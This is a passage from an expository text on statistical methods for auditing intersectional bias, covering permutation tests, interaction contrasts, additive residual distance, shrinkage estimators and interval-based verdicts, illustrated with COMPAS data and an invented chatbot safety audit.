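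In COMPAS, the scan looked for groups in which people who did not reoffend were unusually likely to have a "high-risk" label. Among Black defendants, it flagged men. Among men who did not reoffend, 44% of Black men had the label, compared with 19% of other men. This disparity was significant, but most of it is visible without combining race and gender, since 42% of all Black defendants who did not reoffend had the label, compared with 20% of other defendants. The scan also found a significant disparity for people under 25 arrested for a felony. Among those who did not reoffend, 55% had the label, compared with 29% of older people arrested for felonies. The 2026 version of the paper also reports significant intersectional biases in a model trained on German credit data.

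A search should not simply look for the largest gap, because that gap may come from very few people. When the protected class was people charged with misdemeanours, the scan picked out Native American defendants with one to five earlier offences. All of them had a "high-risk" label and nobody in the comparison group did, but this gap of 100 percentage points came from two people in one group and one in the other. The subgroup's score was 1.67, compared with 100.9 for Black men.

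Each permutation test covers the search within one protected class. An auditor who scans for bias by race, then gender, then age runs several tests and still has to correct for multiple testing. The shuffle also removes any connection between the protected class and the other traits. If Black defendants have longer criminal records, the shuffled data lose that difference, although a fair system could have produced it. Boxer and colleagues warn that poor estimates of the expected results during the shuffles can cause the method to miss real bias.

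### Why the shuffled average is not a correction

When a true disparity exists, subtracting the average shuffled gap from the observed gap underestimates it. Subtraction works on average in the invented audit because there is no true disparity, and the typical observed gap and the average shuffled gap are both 18 points.

Suppose there are two cells of 50, and one has a true unsafe rate of 10%. The table shows what happens, according to the bell curve, as the other cell's true rate rises:

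| True gap (points) | Average observed gap | Average shuffled gap | Observed minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 13.6 |

Sampling error adds 4.8 points to the average observed gap when there is no true gap, but almost nothing when the true gap is 20 points, so subtracting the shuffled average would understate a true gap of 10 points by half and one of 20 points by a third. The shuffled average also grows with the true gap, because a larger gap moves the combined rate closer to 50%, which makes the shuffled results noisier.

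Subtracting the amount expected by chance works better for the variance of the rates, as in the correction by Lum and colleagues, than for the highest-minus-lowest gap. For that gap, the auditor can report the observed value next to the average and 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps. Readers can then see what chance alone would produce without mistaking the difference between the observed gap and the average shuffled gap for an estimate of harm.

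### Groups that bring different cases

A small p-value shows that chance is a poor explanation for a gap, but the chatbot may still respond to everyone in the same way. The groups may simply bring it different problems. In the made-up data below, the unsafe rate depends only on the subject of the conversation:

| Subject | Teenagers | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 25% (50 of 200) | 25% (50 of 200) |
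| Everything else | 5% (10 of 200) | 5% (70 of 1,400) |
| All conversations | 15% (60 of 400) | 7.5% (120 of 1,600) |

Teenagers receive unsafe responses twice as often as adults because half their conversations are about self-harm. An ordinary shuffle would produce a 7.5-point gap less than once in 10,000 tries, so the result is highly statistically significant.

To remove the effect of the subject, the auditor can shuffle within *strata*, which are sets of similar cases. In this example, the auditor shuffles age among the 400 conversations about self-harm and, separately, among the other 1,600. Every shuffled data set still has 200 self-harm conversations with teenagers. The shuffled gaps now average 7.5 points, the same as the real gap, so the auditor concludes that the chatbot treats teenagers and adults alike when they raise the same subject. Shuffling positives and negatives separately,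 the remedy for unequal numbers of positives, is the same method with strata defined by the true outcome.

*A partition-based approach to identify gene-environment interactions in genome wide association studies* shows when stratifying matters, using blood pressure data from 20 families. Average systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) was similar across families, and shuffling everyone together gave largely the same results as shuffling within families, except in the analysis of age. Average diastolic pressure (the lower number) differed between families, and the two methods disagreed considerably. The paper treats the results that account for family as more reliable.

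Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that we should expect such differences. They analysed six ways in which groups can differ, for example in their features or in how common the outcome is. Even the best possible model does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the six. They recommend adjusting for differences by reweighting instead of shuffling. In the example above, the auditor would reweight all 2,000 conversations so that those about self-harm count for half of the total, as they do for teenagers. The overall unsafe rate then becomes 15%, the same as the teenagers' rate.

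Pfohl and colleagues applied this method to US census data. Differences in people's other characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for a model that predicted income than for one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance. They advise auditors to choose which characteristics to adjust for based on what they know about how the groups come to differ. In a chatbot audit, auditors could reasonably adjust for the subject of a user's first message. Adjusting for the length of the conversation could hide part of the harm, because the chatbot's own answers affect that length.

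Strata can also be too fine. If all the users who raise a certain subject are teenagers, shuffling age labels within that subject changes nothing, and those conversations provide no information about whether the chatbot treats teenagers and adults differently. An auditor who stratifies by subject, language and time of day may have few cases left to compare.

Even a sound adjustment does not show whether a gap is acceptable. Pfohl and colleagues caution that adjusted comparisons can make a poor model look fair, because they cannot distinguish a gap that any model would show from one that a better model would avoid. In the example, the stratified shuffle detected no unequal treatment, but the teenagers still receive twice as many unsafe responses per conversation. That disadvantage would disappear if the developer reduced the unsafe rate for self-harm to 5%.

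## Testing whether a combination of traits has an effect of its own

Suppose women over 60 get more unsafe responses than other users, and the gap is too large for chance to explain. An auditor might then make any of three claims:

- **Some group differs.** The chatbot does not treat everyone alike.
- **This cell differs from the rest.** Women over 60 have a different unsafe rate from everyone else.
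- **The combination has an effect of its own.** The rate for women over 60 differs from what the separate effects of being a woman and being over 60 add up to.

Only the last of these claims is about an interaction, and evidence for the others does not support it. The made-up true rates below, for 500 conversations in each group, show why:

| True unsafe rate | Under 60 | Over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 15% |
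| Women | 15% | 20% |

Being a woman adds five points at either age, being over 60 adds five points for either gender, and the combination adds ten. Some groups clearly differ, and women over 60 differ from everyone else, whose average rate is 13.3%. But the combination has no effect of its own. The usual measure of this is the *interaction contrast*, which takes the rate for women over 60, subtracts the rates for the two groups that share one of their traits, and adds back the rate for the group that shares neither:

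20 − 15 − 15 + 10 = 0

An auditor who only checks whether the combined group fares worse than groups sharing just one of its traits would still call this result intersectional, since women over 60 have a higher rate than both younger women and older men. Conversely, in the earlier table of two genders and two ethnic groups, neither trait had an effect alone, but the interaction contrast was 16 points.

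Interactions are also harder to detect than the effects of single traits. The gender effect is the average of the gaps between women and men in the two age groups, while the interaction contrast is the difference between those gaps. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large, at 3.2 points instead of 1.6. With these 2,000 conversations, an uncorrected test would detect a five-point gender effect in almost nine audits out of ten, but a five-point interaction in only about a third.

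### What the ordinary shuffle removes

Shuffling the labels removes the effects of gender and age and any interaction between them, so all four groups have an expected rate of 15%. In the example, fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 would produce a ten-point gap between the highest and lowest groups. This is strong evidence that identity matters, but it does not show whether the traits interact.

Shuffling within strata doesn't solve the problem, although Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, recommend constraining the shuffle to handle other influences on the outcome. Shuffling gender within each age group preserves the effect of age but removes the effect of gender along with the interaction. If the auditor holds both traits fixed, there is nothing left to shuffle. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* explains that cases are not exchangeable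 in a test for an interaction if the traits also have effects of their own.

### Comparing a combination with each of its parts

An early permutation audit of combined groups shows how easy it is to confuse the claims. In *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, Tan and Celis (2019) studied the lists of numbers that older language models such as BERT and GPT-2 use to represent words. They measured how much closer the representation of each first name in a set was to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. They then compared the names of white men with those of three other groups, and tested each difference for significance by shuffling names between the two groups being compared.

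In one version of GPT-2, the effect size was 1.06 for white women's names, 1.43 for Black men's and 1.64 for Black women's. With one exception, every significant effect for Black women's names was larger than the effects for race or gender alone. Tan and Celis concluded that there is more bias against intersectional identities than against their constituent identities.

That claim concerns each part separately rather than their sum. Adding the effect sizes would not settle the matter either. Each effect size is a difference divided by the standard deviation of all the names in the comparison, and with two equal groups this ratio cannot exceed 2, so no group could reach 2.49, the sum of 1.06 and 1.43. Tan and Celis acknowledge that more work is needed to establish how the identities interact.

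Rahul and colleagues call this kind of comparison the *single-attribute baseline* and argue that it is common in audits of language models. In their own audit, they had models rate 10,000 invented Indian personas on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. Each persona's scores form a profile, a point in a space with one dimension per score. A trait's *shift* is the distance and direction from the average profile of all personas to the average profile of those with the trait.

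Let *u* and *v* be the shifts of two traits and *w* the shift of the cell that combines them. With ‖ ‖ for length, the single-attribute baseline flags the cell if its *excess* is positive:

excess = ‖*w*‖ − max(‖*u*‖, ‖*v*‖)

In one example, a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. If the effects simply add, a Muslim woman is three points higher on one scale and four on the other. By Pythagoras, that puts her five points from the reference, farther than either trait alone would, so the excess is positive even though the traits don't interact.

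Their Proposition 3.1 states exactly when this happens. If the traits do not interact, then *w* = *u* + *v*, and the excess is positive if and only if

*u* · *v* > −½ min(‖*u*‖², ‖*v*‖²)

To prove this, suppose *u* is at least as long as *v*. The excess is positive when ‖*u* + *v*‖² is greater than ‖*u*‖². The difference between them is ‖*v*‖² + 2*u* · *v*, which is positive when *u* · *v* is greater than −½‖*v*‖².

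For two shifts of equal length, the condition holds whenever the angle between them is less than 120 degrees. If one shift is twice as long as the other, the limit is about 104 degrees, and it approaches 90 as the lengths become more unequal. Two traits that affect unrelated scores have shifts at right angles, so they always meet the condition. In synthetic data with no interaction, Rahul and colleagues found a positive excess in 75.5% of cells when they used nine summary scores, and in 89.5% when they used the individual questionnaire items.

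A single unsafe rate can only go up or down. The excess is always positive when both traits raise the rate, and always negative when one raises it and the other lowers it.

The single-attribute baseline can also miss real interactions. Suppose an interaction moves the Muslim woman in the example by another 1.5 points. Her distance from the reference grows from 5 to 6.5 if the interaction moves her directly away from it, but only to 5.2 if it moves her at a right angle to that direction. If being Muslim lowered anxiety by four points instead of raising depression, the two effects would nearly cancel, leaving her one point from the reference. An interaction of 1.5 points could then take her no farther than 2.5. That is less than the four points for Muslims in general, so the excess would stay negative.

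### Measuring the distance from the additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues replace the comparison with each part by a comparison with the sum. They fit a regression called the *additive model*, which gives every value of every trait its own coefficient and has no terms for combinations. For the invented chatbot audit, it would be:

predicted rate = constant + age effect + gender effect + ethnic group effect

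The regression coefficients are the values that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. The model should contain every trait in the audit, even when the auditor is testing only one pair. If a cell contained unusually many poor personas by chance, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction in a model without income.

The *residual* is a persona's actual profile minus the predicted one. The *additive residual distance* (ARD) of a cell is the length of its average residual:

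ARD = ‖(1/*n*) Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)‖

Here *yᵢ* is the actual profile of persona *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the prediction, and the sum runs over the *n* personas in the cell. For a single rate, the formula gives the size of the gap between the observed rate and the average prediction. With two traits and equally common combinations, the signed gap is the cell's rate minus the rates for its two traits, plus the overall rate. For women over 60 in the example, it is 20 − 17.5 − 17.5 + 15 = 0.

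The ARD understates an interaction that affects only one group. If the rate for women over 60 were 30% instead of 20%, the interaction contrast would be ten points. But the regression would attribute part of the increase to women in general and part to older people in general, so it would predict 27.5% and the ARD would be only 2.5 points. The other three groups would also differ from their predicted rates by 2.5 points, so the auditor could not tell from the ARD which group was unusual.

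An interaction is easier to locate in a larger table. With four age bands and five ethnic groups of equal size, an extra ten points in one cell would give that cell an ARD of six points and no other cell more than two. A strong interaction still affects the other cells in its row and column, and Rahul and colleagues warn against counting flagged cells in the same table as separate findings. They add the strongest cell to the additive model and retest the others. They treat this only as a diagnostic, because they choose the strongest cell using the same data as the retest.

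### A null that keeps each trait's own effect

To judge whether an ARD is larger than chance would produce, the auditor needs data in which single traits have their real effects but combinations have none. The statisticians David Freedman and David Lane proposed a way to generate such data in 1983. The version that Rahul and colleagues use has four steps:

1. Fit the additive model and separate each persona's profile into a prediction and a residual.
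2. Keep the prediction, flip the sign of the whole residual with a probability of one half, and add the two together again.
3. Refit the additive model to the new data and recalculate the ARD of every cell.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and set one threshold for all cells from the largest standardized ARD in each repetition, as in the permutation baseline.

Flipping the signs of the residuals leaves the predictions unchanged, so the effects of single traits are preserved. An interaction shifts every residual in a cell in the same direction. Flipping reverses about half of those residuals, so the interaction cancels out. The size of each persona's random variation stays the same.

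Freedman and Lane's original procedure shuffles the residuals among cases instead of flipping their signs. Both versions are approximate because estimated residuals depend on one another even when the underlying errors are independent, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* explains. In that paper's simulations of ten methods, Freedman and Lane's was one of the two that best combined control of false positives with power. Shuffling requires the errors to be exchangeable. Flipping signs allows some cases to be noisier than others, but the errors must be independent and as likely to be positive as negative.

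Unsafe responses don't meet either requirement well. At a predicted rate of 10%, the residual is +90 points for an unsafe response and −10 for a safe one, which is far from symmetric. The residuals also vary more in groups with higher rates, so they are not exchangeable between groups. The auditor can instead simulate new yes-or-no results, giving each conversation the probability of an unsafe response that the additive model predicts. The auditor then refits the model and sets the threshold from the largest standardized gaps, as before. This method preserves the realistic, lopsided noise in small cells.

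### False flags and missed interactions

Rahul and colleagues tested these methods on 150 synthetic data sets, each with 738 cells that combined two traits. They built the data from the real answers of three language models. They gave each persona the overall average plus the shifts of its six traits and its own leftover variation with a random sign, so single traits had realistic effects but no combination had an effect of its own. They then added interactions of known size to measure how many each method finds.

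| Measure and null | Data sets with a false flag | False flags per data set | Planted interactions found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, ordinary shuffle | 100% | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
| Excess, Freedman-Lane | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| ARD, Freedman-Lane | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

With the ordinary shuffle, the single-attribute baseline wrongly flagged about 9% of all cells. These flags are false only as claims about interactions. Single traits have effects in the synthetic data, so many of the flagged cells do differ from the average, and an auditor who reported only that difference would have been correct.

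Changing the null removed nearly all the false flags, even though the excess is a poor measure of interaction. The excess is still positive for most cells, but it is just as positive in the null data, so the bias cancels. The ARD's rate of 8.7% is above the 5% target, but 150 data sets are too few to measure it precisely. In 22 further checks with 500 data sets each, the rate ranged from 2.6% to 7.0%. The table covers continuous scores, and rounding answers to a few categories causes more false flags.

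The gap between 32% and 84% is less impressive than it looks. The planted interactions followed a pattern that the ARD test had itself flagged in real answers, so they were of a kind that it detects well. Rahul and colleagues say that this test shows realistic structure "rather than a fair contest". A better comparison comes from planting interactions of the same size in different directions, measured in standard deviations of the residuals:

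| Size | Direction | Found with excess | Found with ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Away from the average | 43% | 38% |
| 0.4 | At a right angle | 0% | 53% |
| 0.8 | Away from the average | 93% | 90% |
| 0.8 | At a right angle | 35% | 97% |

Both rows of each size use the Freedman-Lane null. The ARD's advantage comes entirely from the interactions at a right angle. These matter when an audit measures many things at once, because most directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to any given one. When the auditor measures only an unsafe rate, these interactions do not exist, and the most important choice is to use a null that keeps the effects of single traits. The ARD is still the safer measure when one trait raises the rate and the other lowers it.

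Another option is an ordinary regression with an interaction term, which Rahul and colleagues ran separately for each score, with a Bonferroni correction. With standard errors that allow the noise to differ between cells, it detected 76% of the planted pattern and produced a false flag in 9.3% of data sets, close to the ARD's results. When the whole interaction was in one questionnaire item, the regression detected 97% of the planted cells and the ARD detected 53%, because a change in one item has little effect on a distance across all of them. But only about half of the regression's flags were correct, compared with 98% for the ARD. With the classical formula for standard errors, which assumes equal noise in every cell, the regression produced a false flag in every item-level data set.

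All of these tests cover pairs of traits. Rahul and colleagues found that a large effect of three traits together also shows up in each pair of those traits. A pair may therefore be flagged partly because of a third trait.

### Why summary metrics cannot tell the difference

An auditor cannot avoid this problem by choosing a metric designed for intersectional fairness. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested several such metrics on synthetic loan decisions. They distinguish *multiple discrimination*, in which the effects of gender and race simply add, from *intersectional discrimination*, in which only the interaction has an effect, and *compounded discrimination*, which has both. They generated a data set of 10,000 applicants for each type, plus one with no bias and one with bias on a single trait.

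Kanubala and Valera applied four metrics to the decisions. All four gave higher values for multiple discrimination than for intersectional discrimination, and the highest values for compounded discrimination. They conclude that the metrics are more sensitive to added biases than to interactions.

Their ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how strong they made each type of bias and because their "intersectional" data do not match their own definition. Under that definition, neither gender nor race should make a difference when considered alone. In the data, however, the effect added for Black women also changes the average for all women and for all Black applicants.

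Their second experiment is more convincing. They varied the strength of the added biases in one set of data and of the interaction in another, and every metric rose steadily in both cases. The same value can therefore come from either source. This follows from how such metrics work, since they use only the groups' rates and ignore which traits the groups share. Consider two chatbots:

| Unsafe rate | Men under 60 | Women under 60 | Men over 60 | Women over 60 | Highest minus lowest | Interaction contrast |
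|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 10 points | 0 |
| Chatbot B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |

The highest rate is also twice the lowest for both chatbots. A metric based on these two extremes would give both chatbots the same unfairness score, and a permutation test of that metric would not distinguish them either.

### Points, ratios and odds

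Whether two effects "add" depends on the scale. VanderWeele and Knol, in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, discuss the two usual choices, additive and multiplicative, and how they relate to common statistical models. For chatbot A, being a woman or being over 60 raises the unsafe rate by five points, but it also multiplies the rate by 1.5. The prediction for women over 60 depends on how the auditor combines these effects:

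| Scale | Usual model | Predicted rate for women over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Linear | 20% |
| Ratios of rates | Log-linear | 22.5% |
| Ratios of odds | Logistic | 21.9% |

The true rate is 20%, so there is no interaction in percentage points. On the other two scales the interaction is negative, meaning that women over 60 fare slightly better than predicted. An auditor who used logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, could reach a different conclusion from one who used a linear model on the same data.

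If both traits have an effect, there must be an interaction on either the additive or the multiplicative scale, as the lecture notes *Interaction 2023* point out. Suppose the lowest group has a rate of *p*, and the two traits multiply it by *r* and *s*. Adding the effects predicts *p*(*r* + *s* − 1) for the combination, while multiplying them predicts *prs*. These predictions differ by *p*(*r* − 1)(*s* − 1), which is zero only if one of the traits has no effect.

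Percentage points are usually the more useful scale for a safety audit because they correspond to numbers of people. An interaction of five points means five more unsafe responses per 100 conversations than the separate effects predict. The lecture notes recommend reporting both scales, which also stops auditors from picking the one that gives the answer they prefer.

Even percentage-point comparisons can mislead when rates are near 0% or 100%. If a chatbot refuses 50% of one group's requests and each of two traits adds 30 points, the additive prediction for the combination is 110%. The actual rate can't exceed 100%, so the traits will appear to interact.

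### Harm without an interaction

A system can serve a group badly even when the group's disadvantages only add up, with no interaction between them. Women over 60 who use chatbot A get unsafe responses twice as often as younger men. Their two disadvantages are additive, so an auditor who reported only interactions would leave out one of the worst-served groups. The strictest reading of intersectionality still seems to favour testing for interactions. Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and Rahul and colleagues take that sum as their baseline, though they call this a working definition and not the theory's own.

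An interaction also doesn't always mean harm. The ARD is a length, so it is just as large when a group fares better than predicted as when it fares worse. The auditor has to check the sign of the residual and then judge the group's actual rate. Rahul and colleagues say that their method does not measure harm.

The distinction does affect the remedy. The developer of chatbot A could bring the rate for women over 60 down to 10% by fixing how the chatbot treats women and how it treats older people, as two separate problems. For chatbot B, tests on all women or all older people would understate the problem, so the developer would need to examine conversations with older women in particular.

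Whether a combination of traits has an effect of its own can also matter in law. Kanubala and Valera note that people who face multiple discrimination can bring a complaint about each trait separately, but legal frameworks in the EU and the US often make no explicit provision for harm that arises only from a combination. They cite *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin*, a case in which age and sexual orientation together created a disadvantage that neither would have caused alone.

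A test may also find no interaction because there is too little data. In the invented audit, after correction for 40 tests, one cell's rate would have to be about 20 percentage points above the additive prediction for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. Detecting that the cell differs from the rest takes only 17 points, because the additive model attributes part of the cell's excess to the individual traits. The auditor can report that the data are compatible with additive effects, but should also give the range of interactions that the data do not rule out.

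## Estimating and reporting cells that stay uncertain

A cell that the test does not flag may still be unsafe. In the invented audit, a cell with double the normal risk reaches the corrected cut-off of 13 unsafe responses only about one time in five. When it does, its observed rate is at least 26% and averages 28%, so a true gap of 10 points looks like 18 on average.

The auditor therefore needs better estimates than the raw rates, and an honest way to report the cells that the data leave open.

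### Pulling small cells toward the rest of the data

*Shrinkage* pulls the estimate for a small cell toward what the rest of the data predict. In the simplest version, the prediction is the overall rate. If *Y* is the cell's observed rate and *m* the overall rate, then:

shrunken estimate = *m* + *w*(*Y* − *m*), where *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

σ² is the sampling variance of the cell's rate, and τ² is the variance of the true rates across cells. The weight *w* is the share of the estimate that comes from the cell's own data. Herlihy and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the true rates and the sampling errors follow bell curves. Statisticians call the method *empirical Bayes* because the auditor estimates τ² and *m* from the same data.

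Suppose a cell has 10 unsafe responses out of 50, a rate of 20% against an overall 10%. Its sampling variance, calculated from the overall rate, is 18 squared percentage points. If the true rates of the 40 cells have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, τ² is 9. The weight on the cell's own rate is then 9/(9 + 18), or one third, and the estimate is 10 + 10/3 = 13.3%.

The auditor gets the same answer by adding 100 imaginary conversations, 10 of them unsafe, to the cell's real 50. That makes 20 unsafe responses out of 150. The number 100 is the variance of a single response (0.09) divided by τ² (0.0009), and it is the same for every cell, so small cells move the most:

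| Conversations in the cell | Weight on the cell's own data | Estimate if the observed rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 10.9% |
| 50 | 33% | 13.3% |
| 200 | 67% | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 19.1% |

When all cells are the same size, the estimate of τ² is the corrected variance from Lum and colleagues, which is the observed variance of the rates minus the sampling variance. In the invented audit, the true τ² is zero, and the estimate is also zero in about half of such audits. In those audits, every cell's estimate equals the overall rate, which is the right answer.

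Shrinkage makes some estimates worse but reduces the error on average. If the true rates vary across cells with a standard deviation of 3 points, the typical error of a cell's estimated rate falls from 4.2 points to 2.4. If the assumptions hold, the shrunken estimates are also right on average for the cells that looked worst, so shrinkage removes the exaggeration in flagged cells.

### Borrowing from related groups

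The overall rate is a crude prediction for women over 60 if the chatbot serves all older people badly. *Structured regression*, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, predicts each cell's rate from its single traits and, if the auditor wishes, from other facts such as the number of earlier hospital visits. The regression also has a separate term for every cell, so it can reproduce the raw rates exactly. The fitted coefficients are those that minimize:

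Σ (predicted rate − observed rate)²/σ² + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values)

Dividing by σ² gives noisy cells less influence. The second part is a penalty that removes terms the data do not support. When λ is zero, the estimates equal the raw rates, and when λ is very large, every cell gets the same average. The auditor chooses the λ whose estimates best predict held-out data.

To test the method, they treated nearly 74,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients as the ground truth and drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions. From each sample, they estimated how well a model predicted readmission for 32 groups. Structured regression, empirical Bayes and the older James-Stein shrinkage formula were all much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The three were about equally accurate, so an auditor loses little accuracy by using the simple formula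 above.

The intervals improved much less. Those from structured regression contained the true value about as often as they should, but they were at most about 20% narrower than ordinary ones. The intervals for the share of readmitted patients that the model missed were wide and overlapped for most groups. Herlihy and colleagues conclude that the samples were too small to show whether performance differed between groups, and that the result is not evidence of equal performance.

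They also compared regressions with and without interaction terms, using data on five commercial speech recognition systems tested on 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers, who were Black and white men and women. When the analysis treated every recording as independent, it supported an interaction between race and gender. When it used one average error rate per speaker, race and gender each had a clear effect, but there was no evidence for an interaction. They therefore conclude that the harms are additive, while noting that an interaction may still exist. The second analysis is more trustworthy because recordings of the same voice tend to contain similar errors.

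*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single τ² with several variances. In an audit by age and gender, it models a cell's rate as the sum of an effect shared by all cells, an effect of its age band, an effect of its gender and an effect specific to that cell. Each kind of effect has its own variance. If age matters a lot and gender hardly at all, a cell's estimate draws mainly on other cells in its age band. Multilevel models, which researchers also use to study people who rate chatbot safety, work on the same principle. *SureMap* sets the variances by minimizing Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the squared error without requiring the true rates, so the auditor need not hold out data.

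One test measured how accurately Llama-3-70b, a language model from Meta, predicted people's incomes from census records. SureMap estimated each group's accuracy better than structured regression and a James-Stein formula did, with the largest gains in small groups. SureMap did only about as well as the James-Stein formula in estimating transcription errors by a small version of OpenAI's Whisper. The tests left out groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data, so they do not cover the rarest groups.

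SureMap can also use results from other audits of the same model. The auditors would only have to share each group's average and size and an estimate of the variance, so they could keep the conversations private. In a test on 50 US states and territories, this roughly halved the typical error compared with the raw rates and improved the estimates for all but two of them.

### How shrinkage can hide a real harm

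Suppose 39 cells have a true unsafe rate of 10% and one has a true rate of 30%. The bad cell's observed rate is also 30% (15 of 50). A single bad cell adds little to the variance across 40 cells, so the auditor will typically estimate that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points. Shrinkage then reduces the bad cell's rate from 30% to about 17%. The 95% interval from the empirical Bayes formula is roughly 12% to 22%, which excludes the true rate of 30%.

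The formula fails here because it assumes many mild differences that follow a bell curve, but a safety auditor is often looking for one severe problem. Predictions from single traits fail in the same way when the harm is confined to a combination of traits. The error is largest in very small cells. If all ten responses in a cell were unsafe, adding 100 imaginary conversations would give an estimate of only 18%.

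Khodak and colleagues warn that their method biases estimates toward less disparity, which can make a system look fairer than it is, and they urge readers to look at the intervals too. The bias also affects summary metrics, such as the gap between the highest and lowest rates. If the true rates of 40 cells have a standard deviation of 3 points, the true gap is about 13 points. The gap is about 22 points in the raw rates and between 7 and 8 in the shrunken ones.

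An auditor can avoid most of this danger by testing the raw counts and using shrinkage only to estimate how large a problem is. Testing the raw counts would flag both of these bad cells. Publishing the raw rate next to the shrunken one lets readers see how much of the estimate comes from other people's conversations.

### Intervals for groups of any size

The size-adaptive test by Ferrara and colleagues makes no use of related groups. For groups that meet its minimum of 30 cases per outcome, the auditor uses a *Wald test*, which divides the gap by its standard error and compares the result with the bell curve. For smaller groups, the auditor uses a Bayesian estimate:

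1. Count the unsafe and safe responses inside the group and outside it, and add one to each of the four counts. This represents the flat prior.
2. Draw several thousand sets of four probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which describes the probabilities that are plausible given those counts.
3. Calculate the gap between the group and everyone else in each set.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps, and flag the group if zero lies outside it.

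In the invented audit, a cell with 10 unsafe responses out of 50 has too few unsafe responses for the Wald test. The Bayesian interval for its gap runs from about 1 to 23 percentage points, which excludes zero, so the algorithm flags the cell. But the algorithm considers only one group at a time. If the auditor widens the interval to allow for 40 cells, it includes zero.

An example from the Adult census data shows why small groups need separate treatment. One group had two members, both girls under 18, and the model predicted a high income for neither. The Wald and bootstrap intervals for the group's gap both ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points. For a group of 1,522 people, all three methods nearly agreed.

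With so little data, the prior strongly affects the estimate. A flat prior is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases, one of each outcome, which pulls a tiny group's rate toward 50%. When Ferrara and colleagues instead used a prior based on the training data, the upper end of the interval for the two girls fell from +49 points to between 0 and +4. But a prior based on other people's data brings back the risks of shrinkage.

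*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses these intervals to calculate its significant excess, which is zero for any cell whose interval includes zero. In the paper's simulation of a 15-point gap, groups needed about 30 positive cases before the gap was significant even half the time. A small group can therefore score zero even when the system treats it as badly as a larger group that scores above zero.

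The score can also be positive when there is no disparity, because it uses a separate 95% interval for each cell without correcting for the number of cells. In another experiment, ten groups had no true gap, but at least one crossed the 5% significance threshold in six out of ten runs. The overall score averages across cells, so an excess of 20 points in one of 40 cells adds only half a point. The score is useful for comparing versions of a model on the same data, but it is a poor way to find one badly served group.

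### Who has to prove what

Himmelreich and colleagues set out three requirements for a fairness measure that must work for very small groups. The first, *minimal justice*, is that the standard must not be lower for some groups than for others. The second, *consistent conceptualization*, is that a measure should apply one idea of fairness without exceptions. They argue that Molina and Loiseau's proposed limit fails this requirement because it makes exceptions to equality. The third, *incentive compatibility*, is that nobody should be able to improve a score by avoiding data or by making predictions they know to be wrong.

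Significant excess meets the first two but seems to fail the third. Less data widens the intervals, which can only lower the score, so a developer could improve its score by collecting fewer cases from a badly served group.

Their own proposal turns the optimist's and the pessimist's presumptions into scores. For accuracy, the score is the largest *c* that satisfies one of these conditions for every group, where *a* is the group's accuracy and *n* its size:

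optimist: *c* ≤ *a* + 1.64 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

pessimist: *c* ≤ *a* − 1.64 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

The optimist's score is the strictest standard that no cell has been shown to miss, and the pessimist's score is the strictest that every cell has been shown to meet. In a typical run of the invented audit, the worst cell has an unsafe rate of 20%, plus or minus 9.3 points. The optimist would accept that the chatbot keeps every cell's unsafe rate to 11%, while the pessimist would accept only a ceiling of 30%. For any ceiling in between, the verdict depends on whether the audit must prove that some cell exceeds the ceiling or that every cell stays within it.

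The formula is unreliable for tiny groups. Its margin is zero for a group without errors, so if the system serves a group of one correctly, even the pessimistic estimate for that group is 100% accuracy. In one of their data sets, the pessimistic estimate came from a single person and was −11%, which is impossible for an accuracy. Exact binomial limits avoid both problems.

The optimist's version can also reward a developer for not testing further, since a new sample might reveal a failure. To check for this, Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on growing shares of 18 data sets, and both scores tended to rise. But more training data also improves the model. Adding test conversations to an audit of a finished chatbot does not improve the chatbot, so the experiment does not remove the concern.

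The pessimist's version suits serious harms better, since developers can usually collect more data than users can, but the standard is demanding. Suppose a certificate requires the auditor to show separately for each cell that the unsafe rate is below 20%. The auditor doesn't need to correct for running 40 tests, because a false certificate would require a cell with a true rate of 20% or more to pass its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But a chatbot with a true rate of 10% in every cell would almost never get the certificate with 50 conversations per cell, and would get it in about two audits out of three with 200 per cell.

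### Three verdicts and a results table

A report that sorts cells into "significant" and "not significant" puts safe cells and poorly measured ones in the same category. Three verdicts keep them apart. Suppose the auditor has decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 10 points above everyone else's, which in the invented audit means up to 20%. The interval for each cell's rate then determines the verdict:

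- **Disparity below tolerance shown:** the whole interval is below 20%.
- **Disparity shown:** the interval extends to 20% or higher, but all of it is above everyone else's 10%.
- **Undecided:** any other result.

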